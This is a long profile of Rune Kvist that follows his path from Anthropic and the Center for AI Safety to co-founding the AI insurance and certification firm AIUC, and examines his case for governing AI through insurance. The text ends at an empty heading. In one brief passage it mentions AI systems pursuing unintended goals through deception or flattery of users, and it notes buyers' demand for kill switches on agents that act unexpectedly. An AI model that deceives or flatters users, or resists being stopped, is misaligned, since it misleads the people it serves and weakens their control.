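# Rune Kvist: from Anthropic to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company

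## Oxford, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety

Rune Kvist is co-founder and chief executive of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents. These are systems that act for a person or company with little supervision, for example by answering customers, writing code or analysing data. Underwriting is the process by which an insurer judges a risk and decides whether to cover it, on what terms and at what price. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025. Before that, Kvist worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a job that combined product work with go-to-market work, which includes finding buyers, pricing, selling and forming partnerships. Kvist has also sat on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale dangers from AI.

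Kvist's career is of interest mainly because it began on the commercial side of a leading AI developer and then changed direction. Kvist now runs a company that prices the risks businesses face when they use AI, and argues publicly that insurers can push AI companies toward safer products faster than legislators can. How much this background strengthens that argument depends on what Kvist did at Anthropic and how long Kvist has been interested in safety. The public evidence on both points is thin, and most of it comes from Kvist, from AIUC and its investors, or from journalists writing in the week of the launch.

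### Oxford and the move to the United States

Kvist has a degree in Philosophy, Politics and Economics from Oxford, according to Cosmos Institute's interview with Kvist, *What Will You Build For*. The institute runs fellowships for technologists interested in philosophy, and its venture arm has backed AIUC. *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025), an article for the newsletter Upstarts, also mentions Oxford and adds that Kvist moved to the United States in 2022 to join Anthropic.

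Neither account includes the years at Oxford, or where Kvist lived and worked before the move. The launch coverage in Fortune, VentureBeat and Insurance Journal starts with Kvist's time at Anthropic. These sources therefore don't show whether Kvist came to Anthropic from another commercial job, from policy work or more or less straight from university.

The degree is not technical, which fits a commercial role. It also fits the philosophical influences Kvist lists for the Cosmos Institute: Benjamin Franklin as a founder of fire insurance, the economist Friedrich Hayek for his work on prices and dispersed knowledge, and Florence Nightingale for making the causes of disease visible.

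### A commercial job before there was a product

Anthropic was barely a year old when Kvist arrived. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2023) that the founders had left OpenAI because they wanted a company that worked on both the size of models and their values. They believed in making models larger, but they also believed that more computing power would not determine what a model's values should be.

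For most of 2022, Anthropic had nothing on general sale. Amodei said on a podcast that an early version of Claude existed in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He said Anthropic held it back because he and colleagues feared setting off a race in which competitors would ship powerful systems without adequate safeguards, and he called the decision "very commercially expensive". He was describing, years later, a choice that reflects well on the company he runs. ChatGPT was clearly released first, though. Louzon, in a business blog, dates Claude's commercial release to March 2023.

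VentureBeat dates Kvist's arrival at Anthropic to early 2022. In *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), a short video interview by Orrick, a law firm that represents AIUC, Kvist dates it more loosely to "a little bit before ChatGPT came out". If VentureBeat's date is right, Kvist spent about a year in a product and sales job at a company with no product on the open market. Such a job would ordinarily involve working out what the model could be used for, which businesses might pay for it, and what they would need to see first. None of the launch profiles describes Kvist's daily work, names a customer Kvist brought in or credits Kvist with a particular product decision.

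Amodei told Fortune in September 2023 that many of Anthropic's early customers were enterprises that cared a great deal about models not behaving unpredictably or making up facts. Kvist raised similar concerns with Orrick two years later, saying for example that a company that moves quickly with AI may end up in the news because its chatbot invented a refund policy. It is plausible that AIUC grew out of sales conversations at Anthropic, but this is an inference from the two interviews, and Kvist does not make the connection in the one with Orrick.

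### What the job was called

The fullest description of Kvist's role at Anthropic is "first product and go-to-market hire". It appears in Fortune's report on the launch, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), and in Insurance Journal's summary of AIUC's own announcement. VentureBeat uses nearly the same words. The Cosmos Institute's "first product/commercial hire" means the same, since go-to-market work is commercial.

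Konrad calls Kvist "an early product hire" rather than the first, and The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) calls him only "an early Anthropic employee". Both descriptions are consistent with his having been the first product hire.

The description "product lead" comes from the author note to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion piece for the publication Transformer that Kvist wrote with the AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and Cristian Trout, a policy researcher who consults for the company. "Lead" suggests responsibility for a product or for other people, while "first hire" gives only the order of arrival and leaves open whether Anthropic's founders had been doing the product work themselves until then. Kvist could well have been both, starting as the first hire and becoming a lead as the team grew, but none of these sources mentions a promotion or the size of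 a team.

Only a VentureBeat subheading calls Kvist an "executive". The article itself describes him as "an early Anthropic hire" and as the first product and go-to-market hire, and nothing in it supports the higher title. The word is probably an editor's embellishment, and there is no good reason to repeat it. The article also runs several investors together, so that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann appears to have been head of information security at Google Cloud and MongoDB as well. In Goldman's report, the security heads are other people.

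Almost all of this comes from Kvist or AIUC. Goldman and VentureBeat interviewed Kvist, Insurance Journal worked from the company's announcement, and the Cosmos Institute has invested in the firm. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's note on Kvist's September 2026 interview with the engineering podcast Latent Space, also refers to "Anthropic's first product hire", but this repetition adds no independent support.

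Goldman, VentureBeat and Insurance Journal do not quote Anthropic on the role. The closest thing to outside support is that Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among AIUC's first investors. He would know whom Anthropic had hired, and he invested in a firm whose chief executive was publicly using this description, so it is very unlikely to be an outright invention. But his investment is not a statement by Anthropic, and it does not help to decide between "first hire" and "lead".

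### The route into AI safety

When Orrick asked Kvist in 2025 about the path to founding a company, Kvist said it was already obvious on joining Anthropic that AI would be "the most transformative technology that humanity has ever seen". The remark is about the size of the change more than the danger, and people who want to build AI as fast as possible say the same. Kvist also had a company to promote by then, so the remark is weak evidence of what Kvist thought in 2022.

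Kvist explained the worries more clearly in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview with him and Dattani on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host, Nathan Labenz, had invested in AIUC. Kvist began with what most companies fear today, leaked data and public embarrassment, and called these problems "in some ways, mundane". He then turned to larger dangers. Terrorists with access to the equivalent of brilliant scientists could make a new virus far more cheaply, and AI systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend, which currently shows up as deception or flattery of the user.

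Kvist did not expect greater intelligence to remove that second danger, and compared it with human failure. A very clever chief executive no longer makes elementary mistakes in logic, but the same cleverness makes possible fraud on the scale of Enron. The last danger on the list was political. National security leaders who believed that AI would give their own country a decisive advantage might attack their opponents pre-emptively, and this could look like an ordinary military escalation.

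These concerns are close to those of the Center for AI Safety. *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) describes the center's purpose as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI. Konrad cites Kvist's seat on the center's board as a reason to place Kvist nearer the "doomer" end of the usual division between people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up. Kvist rejects that division, and named it when the Cosmos Institute asked which commonly held belief in the tech community is wrong.

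The date of the board seat bears on when Kvist became interested in AI safety. Konrad calls Kvist "a founding board member", while VentureBeat, Insurance Journal and the author note in Transformer mention only a seat on the board. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filing for 2022, dates its formation to April 2022. If Konrad is right, Kvist took the seat within months of starting at Anthropic. The interest in safety would then date from the start of that job or earlier, rather than being picked up from selling models or adopted later to promote AIUC. Kvist would also have been helping to oversee a safety charity while working on the commercial side of an AI developer. If Kvist took the seat later, the interest in safety could have come after the commercial work.

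The center Kvist helped found had five employees in its first year and spent about $817,000 of its $6.7 million in revenue, nearly all of which came from grants, according to Cause IQ. Its research workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, drew more than 140 papers. It also ran a competition to detect hidden malicious behaviour in models and started a fellowship for philosophers. By 2024 its revenue had reached $10.2 million, according to Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of a later filing.

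These summaries do not show when Kvist joined the board. Cause IQ lists Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, Oliver Zhang and Bri Treece, but not Kvist. The list is clearly incomplete, with four entries, two of them for Hendrycks, against five in the site's update log. Lucido counts ten reported officers in the 2024 filing and gives their job titles but not their names. Two of them were unpaid, as outside directors of charities often are, and Kvist may be one of the two. American charities must list every director in their annual returns, paid or not, so the complete filings would show whether Kvist was on the board in each year.

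Konrad is so far the only source for the word "founding". More sources support the seat itself, although Insurance Journal was relaying AIUC's announcement and the Transformer note appeared under Kvist's own byline. VentureBeat and Insurance Journal both describe Kvist as holding the seat at the launch in July 2025. Neither they nor the tax summaries show whether Kvist still holds it.

### Leaving Anthropic

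The launch coverage gives no date for Kvist's departure from Anthropic. VentureBeat reports that Kvist left after coming to care most about how society would deal with the technology. Emergence's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an investor's page, dates AIUC's founding to 2024, but Kvist could have left Anthropic well before the founding or after it. If Kvist had left by the founding, the stay at Anthropic lasted less than three years, and possibly much less.

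## Founding the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company

In a two-sentence explanation for leaving Anthropic, Kvist told VentureBeat that building AI was "very exciting" and would do a lot of good, but that the question that got Kvist up in the morning was how society would deal with "this technology that's washing over us". Kvist didn't criticize Anthropic there, or explain why someone with that worry would go into insurance rather than, say, policy work or research.

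Emergence, a venture capital firm, explained its investment in *AIUC* (2025) and connected the two jobs more closely. It said that Kvist's early days at Anthropic shaped his views on fairness, transparency and good governance, and that those views now underlie AIUC's approach to underwriting. However, Emergence had just invested in the company, and it mentions nothing specific that happened at Anthropic.

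Kvist and co-founders Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang say they spent a year studying insurance before they presented the company in July 2025, which would mean they started in about mid-2024. Dattani and Wang both appear to have held senior jobs elsewhere for part of that year, so probably not all three were studying full-time.

### The co-founders

Dattani knew the insurance industry, whose money AIUC would need. *Rajiv Dattani*, a profile by the consulting firm McKinsey, describes him as a partner in London who advised insurers, asset managers and private-equity firms on strategy, mergers and performance. His work included a change of strategy for a global insurer. He published five articles with the firm between February 2022 and May 2023, mostly on life insurance, savings and insurers' strategy.

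The last of the five is the closest to AIUC's business. It is about alternative capital in property and casualty insurance, the branch that includes liability cover. Investors from outside the insurance industry, such as pension funds, provide this capital and take on part of the risk. A small company that wants to insure AI agents has a related problem, because it must persuade someone with a much larger balance sheet to back its policies.

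AIUC's launch material says Dattani "led work in the global insurance sector". VentureBeat shortened this to "led global insurance work", which could mean that Dattani ran McKinsey's insurance practice worldwide. The McKinsey profile supports only the more modest claim in the launch material. It also shows that Dattani, like Kvist, studied Philosophy, Politics and Economics at Oxford, though neither VentureBeat nor Goldman reports how the founders met.

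After McKinsey, Dattani became chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and has evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. METR's staff page *Rajiv Dattani* describes the job as running METR's operations and its partnerships with AI labs, funders and other evaluators, including the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. Dattani therefore brought contacts among people who test AI models and experience running a testing organisation, more than experience designing the tests. Dattani now sits on METR's board.

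Wang, the chief technology officer, had already started several companies. He recounts in *About Brandon Wang* that he dropped out of Harvard to found Conduit, which analysed emails, calendars and contacts to map a user's relationships. Conduit was acquired in 2019, and in 2020 Wang received a Thiel Fellowship, a grant for young people who build something instead of attending university. He also co-founded Dreambound, a search engine for career education, and was its chief technology officer until he left at the end of 2024.

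AIUC's launch press release, *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (2025), says that Wang "previously founded a consumer underwriting business", while VentureBeat wrote "businesses". Wang's biography does not mention one, and none of the ventures in it, as Wang describes them, involved judging or pricing risk. The phrase may refer to an earlier product of one of these companies or to a venture that Wang left out. It would be useful to know which, because this is the only direct underwriting experience that the press release attributes to any of the three founders. Dattani had advised insurers, which is different from pricing policies.

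Wang's biography describes the venture as "a new company in AI safety". The press release emphasizes businesses that face an "adopt or die" moment and want to use AI before their competitors do. These descriptions would appeal to different people, but Kvist sees no conflict between them because he believes that safer systems will also spread faster.

### When the company began

The Star, reprinting an article from the business magazine Inc., reports that AIUC's team "officially launched in December 2024" and then worked without publicity for about seven months. This agrees with the founding year given by Emergence and with the date Wang left Dreambound. AIUC is often treated as a 2025 company because it became public that July.

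The company's legal name accounts for some of the confusion. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an entry in a database of private investments, lists the firm as Caliber Labs, PBC, established in 2024 and doing business as AIUC. *AIUC Trademark*, a directory entry, confirms the link between the two names. Caliber Labs applied to register "AIUC" as a trademark on 30 March 2026 and gave 23 July 2025, the day of the public launch, as the date of first use. In a trademark application, first use means offering goods or services under the name, so the founders may well have used it among themselves earlier.

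Neither entry gives a date of incorporation, and the company may have been registered before its December start. Without the certificate of incorporation, which would show the exact day, the most reasonable chronology is that the founders set up the company in 2024, considered it officially under way from December, and announced it publicly on 23 July 2025.

It is less clear who worked at the company at the beginning. A copy of METR's staff page from March 2025 still lists Dattani as chief operating officer, although staff pages are often out of date. Preqin names only Kvist and Dattani as founders. Kvist may therefore have been the only one of the three working on the company full-time in 2024, with Wang joining around the turn of the year and Dattani some months later.

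PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic has the same legal form. The new company's structure gives some support to Kvist's stated reason for leaving Anthropic, but not much, because directors have wide discretion in balancing the public purpose against shareholders' interests. The launch press release does not mention the choice of legal form.

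### The seed round

On 23 July 2025 AIUC announced a $15 million seed round led by NFDG, the investment firm of former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman. The Star attributes $10 million of the total to Friedman. AIUC had five employees at the time and planned to double its staff over the next year.

Friedman's interest went back to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code to programmers. Kvist told Goldman that Friedman's customers "were wary of adopting it" because of the risks to intellectual property, such as ending up with code that belonged to someone else. Friedman had since spent a couple of years looking for a startup that would insure AI, and offered to invest after a 90-minute pitch meeting. This account of Friedman's reasoning is Kvist's, and he gave it to promote the company. But it is a believable reason for investing a large sum quickly, since Friedman had seen a good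 product held back by the kind of doubt that AIUC proposed to remove.

Friedman invested in June, shortly before joining Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. Konrad pointed out that Meta was reportedly acquiring a large stake in Friedman's fund, which might make it an indirect shareholder in AIUC. Ben Mann of Anthropic also backed the company, so AIUC began with financial ties to people at two AI developers while offering to judge AI products independently. Whether those ties affect its judgements depends largely on how it runs its audits.

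The investment firms Emergence and Terrain also took part, along with former chief information security officers of Google Cloud and the database company MongoDB. The former security officers may have been useful for more than their money, because people in that job often decide whether a large company can use new software. Konrad also names Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. The Cosmos Institute does not say whether its fund, Cosmos Ventures, invested in this round. The press release does not name the fund, but the fund could be among the unnamed "others" in the list of investors.

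Nathan Labenz joined the seed round and explained why at the start of the interview with Kvist and Dattani on The Cognitive Revolution. A private approach, driven by business customers who want to move quickly but responsibly, seemed to Labenz much more likely than the alternatives to keep getting the details right as the technology changed. Labenz also worried that a few early accidents could set the course of a technology for decades, as with nuclear technology, which gave the world thousands of weapons but not cheap energy.

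The interview is one of the fullest public accounts of the founders' thinking. Labenz asked hard questions, including how anyone can price a risk with so little history, but he had a financial interest in the answers. Emergence also had a financial interest when it praised AIUC for "using real-world data to quantify and price AI risk". Dattani was more cautious, telling Labenz that insurers had hardly any record of losses from AI agents and that AIUC would rely on test results instead.

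Preqin values the company at $57.43 million after the investment. If the whole $15 million bought shares at that price, the new investors received about 26 per cent of AIUC, and Friedman's $10 million bought about 17 per cent. These figures are rough because Preqin does not explain where its valuation comes from. Its entry also omits Wang and places the company in West Sacramento, while the press release and the trademark application both give San Francisco. According to Neely, AIUC had gone on to raise $40 million by September 2026.

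### First reactions

Much of the praise on launch day came from people who were already involved. John Bautista, a partner at AIUC's law firm, Orrick, had helped write AIUC-1, the company's standard for AI agents. He told Goldman that it would make adoption "massively simple". AIUC told Goldman that it was working with several business customers and insurers but could not yet name them. VentureBeat's report named two customers, the customer-support company Ada and the coding company Cognition, but no insurers.

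Press reports also differ on how large the business might become. In Goldman's report, Kvist predicts that insurance for AI agents will be a $500 billion market by 2030, larger than cyber insurance. In The Star, $500 billion is his estimate for business adoption of AI over the next five years, with insurance growing alongside it. The Star's version is much easier to believe, because cyber insurance brought in only a small fraction of that sum after more than two decades. One of the reporters may have misunderstood Kvist, or he may have put it differently in the two interviews.

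To find out what potential customers thought, Konrad spent several days asking early supporters of AIUC and founders of AI startups. Some were optimistic, while others were cynical and saw a "new racket" that startups would have to pay for. This mix was probably to be expected, since the supporters had already made up their minds and the founders would be the ones paying.

Many large companies will not share sensitive data with a software supplier that lacks a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the supplier's security. Startups therefore pay for the audit whether or not they believe it makes their products safer. AIUC compared its own certificate to SOC 2. It also proposed to write the standard, test products against it and arrange the insurance, so a startup could have to pay AIUC more than once to satisfy a single customer.

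Kvist's forecasts did little to calm that fear. Sourcery's *Nat Friedman Leads $15M Seed in AIUC*, the notes to a podcast interview with Kvist about the launch, lists among its main points that every AI agent will need certification and insurance, and includes a single dominant standard among the topics discussed. A founder who doubted the certificate's value would see this as a plan to make it unavoidable. Still, a certificate can be worth its price if it shortens a sale that would otherwise take months. Kvist told VentureBeat that AIUC's tests had already helped Ada close a deal with a large social media company, though this is a single case and the account comes from the seller.

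According to Sourcery, one of the most frequent requests from large buyers was for a "kill switch", a way to stop an agent at once if it began to behave unexpectedly. They wanted to stay in control of the agent, which compensation after the event would not let them do. AIUC responded by checking during its audits whether an agent could be paused or shut down.

Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, had a different objection. "There's no substitute to government regulation," she said in the article that The Star reprinted. Kvist partly agreed, telling the same reporter that governments should play a key part in managing the largest risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. Gebru thought insurers should pay more attention to the risks of AI, but she was concerned that adopting AI rapidly was at odds with reducing its harms, and AIUC was promising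 customers that they could adopt it faster.

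## Kvist's case for governing AI through insurance

Gebru wanted governments to regulate AI, but Kvist, Dattani and Wang expected insurers to do much of that work. They had already explained why in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an essay they published on 15 July 2025, eight days before the launch. They thought superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything, was getting close, and they warned that China might dominate the century if the West alone slowed down. Kvist saw an equal danger in rushing. He told the Cosmos Institute that a serious accident could lead courts and voters to shut AI progress down, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back for a generation.

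The essay's plan consists of 25 actions by 2030. It involves more than $100 billion of investment and includes $25 billion of insurance cover for the companies that develop AI models.

### The incentive flywheel

Kvist and his co-authors call their mechanism the "incentive flywheel". An insurer pays when an insured product fails, so it loses money if it underestimates the risk, and it loses customers if it overestimates the risk. It therefore has a reason to measure risk accurately, and for that it needs a standard, meaning a written list of good practices. Auditors check whether companies meet the standard, since any company can say that it does. The insurer then charges careful companies less than careless ones, and careful companies also find it easier to sell to nervous customers. As their sales grow they need more insurance, and the extra premiums can pay for research and better standards.

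Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that the requirements stay reasonable because nobody buys the insurance if they are too strict, and the insurers pay for the failures if they are too lax. Kvist added that someone always carries the risk, even without a policy. A hospital that decides to use an AI system has implicitly put a price on the system's failures, and Kvist would rather have insurers set that price than thousands of non-specialists.

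The mechanism depends on the law, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. Two readers raised this problem on the technology forum Hacker News, whose discussion of the essay appears on frontpage. One wrote that the scheme fails if society bears the consequences instead of the developer, and the other that it would need large class actions. "brdd", the account that had posted the essay, agreed with the first reader and replied that insurers could clarify liability and leave the developer with part of the loss. But an insurer can clarify only what its policy covers, because courts and legislators decide what a developer owes to the people it harms.

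### Between voluntary promises and detailed rules

Dattani described the policy debate as stuck between two extremes. Either AI developers make voluntary commitments and everyone hopes for the best, or governments impose strict rules. The founders object to voluntary commitments because a company can break its own promise without penalty, whereas an insurer would have money at stake.

Kvist's main objection to detailed regulation is that it is too slow. He told the Cosmos Institute that AI would outpace the state's capacity to deal with it, and that superhuman AI might arrive before the European Union's AI Act took effect. He said regulation "freezes yesterday's knowledge into law". This argument shows Hayek's influence, and Kvist's practical model is Franklin's fire insurer.

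A more recent model comes from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance whom Kvist called an underrated thinker. In Hadfield's "regulatory markets", private organisations compete to set standards, carry out audits and price risk, while the government oversees them and writes the liability rules. Since this leaves the government with a substantial role, Kvist and Gebru disagree more about who should write the detailed requirements than about whether government is needed.

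A California bill, SB 813, would let companies opt into standards set by private bodies and receive some protection from liability in return. Dattani, Kvist's co-founder, liked the private oversight but thought the bill failed to make companies take responsibility for the risks they create. He warned against "safe harbors" that excuse too much.

Kvist rejects the split between "doomers" and accelerationists for a related reason. He told The Cognitive Revolution that racing drivers wear helmets and seatbelts so they can take corners faster, and that companies will likewise deploy AI faster if they can control it. His best example is ChatGPT, which became more useful because its developers had trained it on human feedback, a technique from alignment research. The example works because customers wanted the same thing as safety researchers, but Kvist acknowledged that this is not always so. A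 business buying an AI product may see little reason to check whether the product could help someone launch large cyberattacks, because the victims would mostly be other people.

### Fires, light bulbs and cars

Kvist often supports the argument with history, but some details need checking. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Philadelphia's population grew tenfold in the decade when Franklin founded a fire insurer there, in 1752. The op-ed he co-wrote with Trout and others spreads that growth over the century, which is far more plausible. It also calls the insurer America's first fire insurance mutual, a company owned by its policyholders, but Charleston had one in the 1730s. A great fire ruined the Charleston insurer in 1740. That failure matters for AI because it shows that one event affecting many policyholders at once can destroy the insurer.

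Underwriters Laboratories is a better fit. Insurers were paying for fires caused by electrical wiring, so they funded a laboratory that tested products and certified the safe ones. Kvist dates this to 1900, although the laboratory was founded in 1894. This example has all the parts of the flywheel. But electrical fires were common and mostly small, so insurers could learn from them quickly, which they cannot do with a catastrophe that has never happened.

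The op-ed's third case is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers set up in 1959. The op-ed credits it with contributing to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but more than half of that century had passed before the institute existed. The institute also did not always act before the government, which began crash-test ratings in 1979, 16 years before the institute started its own.

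Insurers also lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory, which complicates the contrast between insurance and regulation. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) treats this as a success and describes insurers as laboratories for future regulation. Trout, now a research fellow at AIUC, also warns that insurers don't usually cooperate in this way.

### Nuclear power and Three Mile Island

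Nuclear power is the most important precedent, because one accident could cost more than any insurer can pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 determines who pays for nuclear accidents in the United States. Kvist called it "the blueprint" in the Cosmos Institute interview and described it as $16 billion of private coverage with a government backstop.

Insurance companies carry only about 3 per cent of that $16 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each nuclear site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that is commercially available. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, which adds up to another $15 billion. A surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion. The owners pay in yearly instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor, so victims could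 wait more than six years for the full amount.

Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that the government would pay for damage above about $15 billion. The act doesn't guarantee this or specify where the money would come from, and Congress would have to approve any such payment. The government's original commitment was firmer. In 1957, when only $60 million of private insurance was available, the government took on the next $500 million, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Trout explains that the government later phased this out, for fear that reactor owners would take less care if taxpayers covered the damage.

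The essay also wrongly claims that private insurance fully covered the cleanup at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They paid promptly, and adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. But this money was compensation for the public, and cleaning up the reactor was a separate, much larger cost.

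*Greater Commitment Needed to Solve Continuing Problems at Three Mile Island*, a report by Congress's audit office (GAO) two years after the accident, describes an owner on the brink of insolvency and a $600 million cleanup that was still unfunded. The governor of Pennsylvania then proposed dividing the cost among the utility industry, the federal government, the owner and its customers, and two states, as GAO later reported. The regulator began requiring owners to insure against cleanup costs only after the accident, and it now sets the minimum at $1.06 billion per site.

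Nuclear insurance does offer good evidence for another of Kvist's claims, that insurers measure risk honestly because they pay for mistakes. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums the accident rate insurers were assuming. The rate was about one case of serious core damage per 400 years of reactor operation, whereas the leading government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000. In 1992 the regulator compared such estimates with actual accidents, and the insurers' figure was the more accurate.

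### Half a trillion dollars

The essay gives $500 billion as the amount of insurance coverage, whereas Goldman reported the figure in Fortune as the size of a market and The Star reported it as business adoption of AI. A sentence from the essay, quoted by a reader on Hacker News, also supports The Star's version by forecasting $500 billion of business spending on AI by 2030.

Coverage is the most insurers could have to pay out, while the size of an insurance market usually means the premiums customers pay in a year. A software company that buys $10 million of coverage at a rate of 1 per cent pays a premium of $100,000. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a nuclear site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of coverage, which is a rate of 0.22 per cent. The table applies that rate, and three ranges given by Trout, to $500 billion of coverage.

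| Type of insurance | Yearly premium as a share of coverage | Premiums on $500 billion of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability, one-reactor site | 0.22% | $1.1 billion |
| Cyber, typical | 0.05–0.5% | $0.25–2.5 billion |
| Technology errors and omissions, typical | 0.3–3% | $1.5–15 billion |
| Catastrophic AI risk, if insurers offered it | 6–10% | $30–50 billion |

Errors and omissions insurance covers a technology company when its product or service fails a customer, so it is the closest match to what AIUC's customers need. Even if premiums were 3 per cent of coverage, insurers would have to provide almost $17 trillion of coverage to collect $500 billion. The essay's figure is ambitious, but the one in Fortune is not credible for 2030.

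### Losses that no insurer can pay

The strongest objection to Kvist's case is that the worst AI disasters would be too large to insure. A Hacker News reader compared them to a collapse of the financial system, which no insurance company could pay for, and argued that nobody can calculate the probability of something that has never happened. Human extinction would be worse still because money would not repair it, and the reader compared insuring against it to buying a policy before playing Russian roulette.

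The account "brdd" replied as "we", apparently for the essay's authors, though it is unclear who wrote the reply. The writer proposed that private markets cover the first $10 billion or more of a loss before a government backstop takes over. They conceded the point about extinction, but argued that insurers can price lesser catastrophes, and that the audits and standards insurers impose would also make many existential risks less likely. This is reasonable where the same safeguard prevents both. But for the very worst risks, insurers would be useful mainly as inspectors, because the premium would not reflect the possible loss.

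Labenz suggested that a few enormous incidents might account for most of the damage from AI. Kvist gave a similar answer, saying that nobody yet knows, and then described the nuclear scheme. The operator accepts liability wherever in the supply chain the fault lies, and in return the law caps its liability. The government covers damage above the cap and gains private auditors with a financial reason to enforce good practice.

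The cap is in tension with Dattani's dislike of safe harbors, since it also frees companies from liability for part of the harm they cause. The difference is that Price-Anderson requires reactor owners to give up most of their legal defences after a severe accident in exchange for the cap. Critics still call the cap a subsidy, and damage can far exceed it. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the Congressional Research Service puts the liability limit for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States at $47.8 billion. Trout is less worried by a cap as long as it is high, because companies probably stop taking extra care beyond a certain level of damage anyway.

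A backstop has support outside AIUC. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare one on the Price-Anderson model for catastrophic AI losses that hit many policyholders at once.

Finally, Kvist says insurers would begin with AI failures that cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, move on to those that cost hundreds of millions or low billions, and eventually cover those that cost tens of billions. They would start with AI agents because agents cause many small incidents, which give insurers data and confidence.

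This is the least convincing part, because insurers may learn little about rare, enormous failures from small ones. Nuclear insurers have not built up from small risks to much larger ones. Trout notes that their maximum coverage, adjusted for inflation, has barely grown since 1957. Insurers may also struggle with the smaller AI risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that agents' abilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability, which makes them harder to insure.

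### When insurance reduces harm

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) is the most careful attempt by anyone close to AIUC to work out when Kvist's mechanism succeeds. AIUC did not fund the paper, and according to a note published with it, the research was finished before Trout joined the company. However, Trout was consulting for AIUC by the time of the op-ed and thanks Dattani in the paper. Despite these ties, some of the paper's conclusions are awkward for AIUC.

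Trout starts from moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay for their mistakes. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Those efforts can achieve the most where companies would otherwise be careless. One such case is a disaster that would cost more than the company owns, because the company wouldn't bear the rest of the cost. Companies may also be careless when they are racing competitors for customers, when their founders are overconfident, or when they expect a government rescue.

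These conditions hold most strongly for catastrophes that strike people who never bought the product. When a product harms its own buyer, the seller already has a reason to improve it, since buyers can go elsewhere. Trout therefore sees much less for insurers to add in such cases. Yet Kvist wants to start with this kind of accident, such as a chatbot giving a customer's clients wrong answers. The one clear benefit Trout does allow is that a third party with money at stake can vouch for a product's safety more credibly than its maker can. That supports AIUC's certificates better than it supports the claim that insurance will govern superintelligence.

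Trout thinks insurers will not cover the catastrophic risks without help. They usually enter a new market by selling small policies and using the resulting losses to decide what to charge, which is roughly how Kvist's ladder would work. But when a new risk is catastrophic, they tend to leave the market. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer AI developers a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe coverage at very high prices, but that the market would not supply much more than $500 million. "brdd" wanted private markets to carry $10 billion, 20 times that amount.

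Past disasters suggest that how well insurers cope depends heavily on whether they had considered the risk beforehand. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while insurers covering business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of coverage at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout does not consider these failures peculiar to insurers, since governments and markets had not foreseen the events either. Trout proposes requiring insurers to search systematically for new threats.

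The larger remedy is a law requiring the few most advanced AI developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of coverage for named catastrophes. The law would bar each developer from using its own insurance company, which would do little to restrain it. The developers could form a mutual, which would give them a shared interest in preventing one another's accidents. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to create a joint pool, as happened with nuclear power. Trout warns against requiring many companies to buy modest policies for a wide range of harms, because insurers would put little effort into each policy and exclude the worst risks.

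Even under the better law, insurance would not address some of the dangers that worry Kvist. Insurance deals with accidents, so a terrorist cannot insure a deliberate attack, although the developer of the model that helped might be liable for it. A policy would not stop a government from attacking a rival because it feared the rival's AI. Trout also takes seriously the worry that effective private oversight could stop governments from building their own expertise, but replies that the threat of government intervention often keeps private regulators effective.

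## How the company certifies and insures AI agents

AIUC's daily business involves much smaller failures than the ones in Trout's paper. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution in November 2025 that a typical customer makes an AI agent and wants to sell it to a bank or a large technology company. The buyer wants the agent tested by someone other than its maker, so it asks for an AIUC-1 report.

### What AIUC-1 requires

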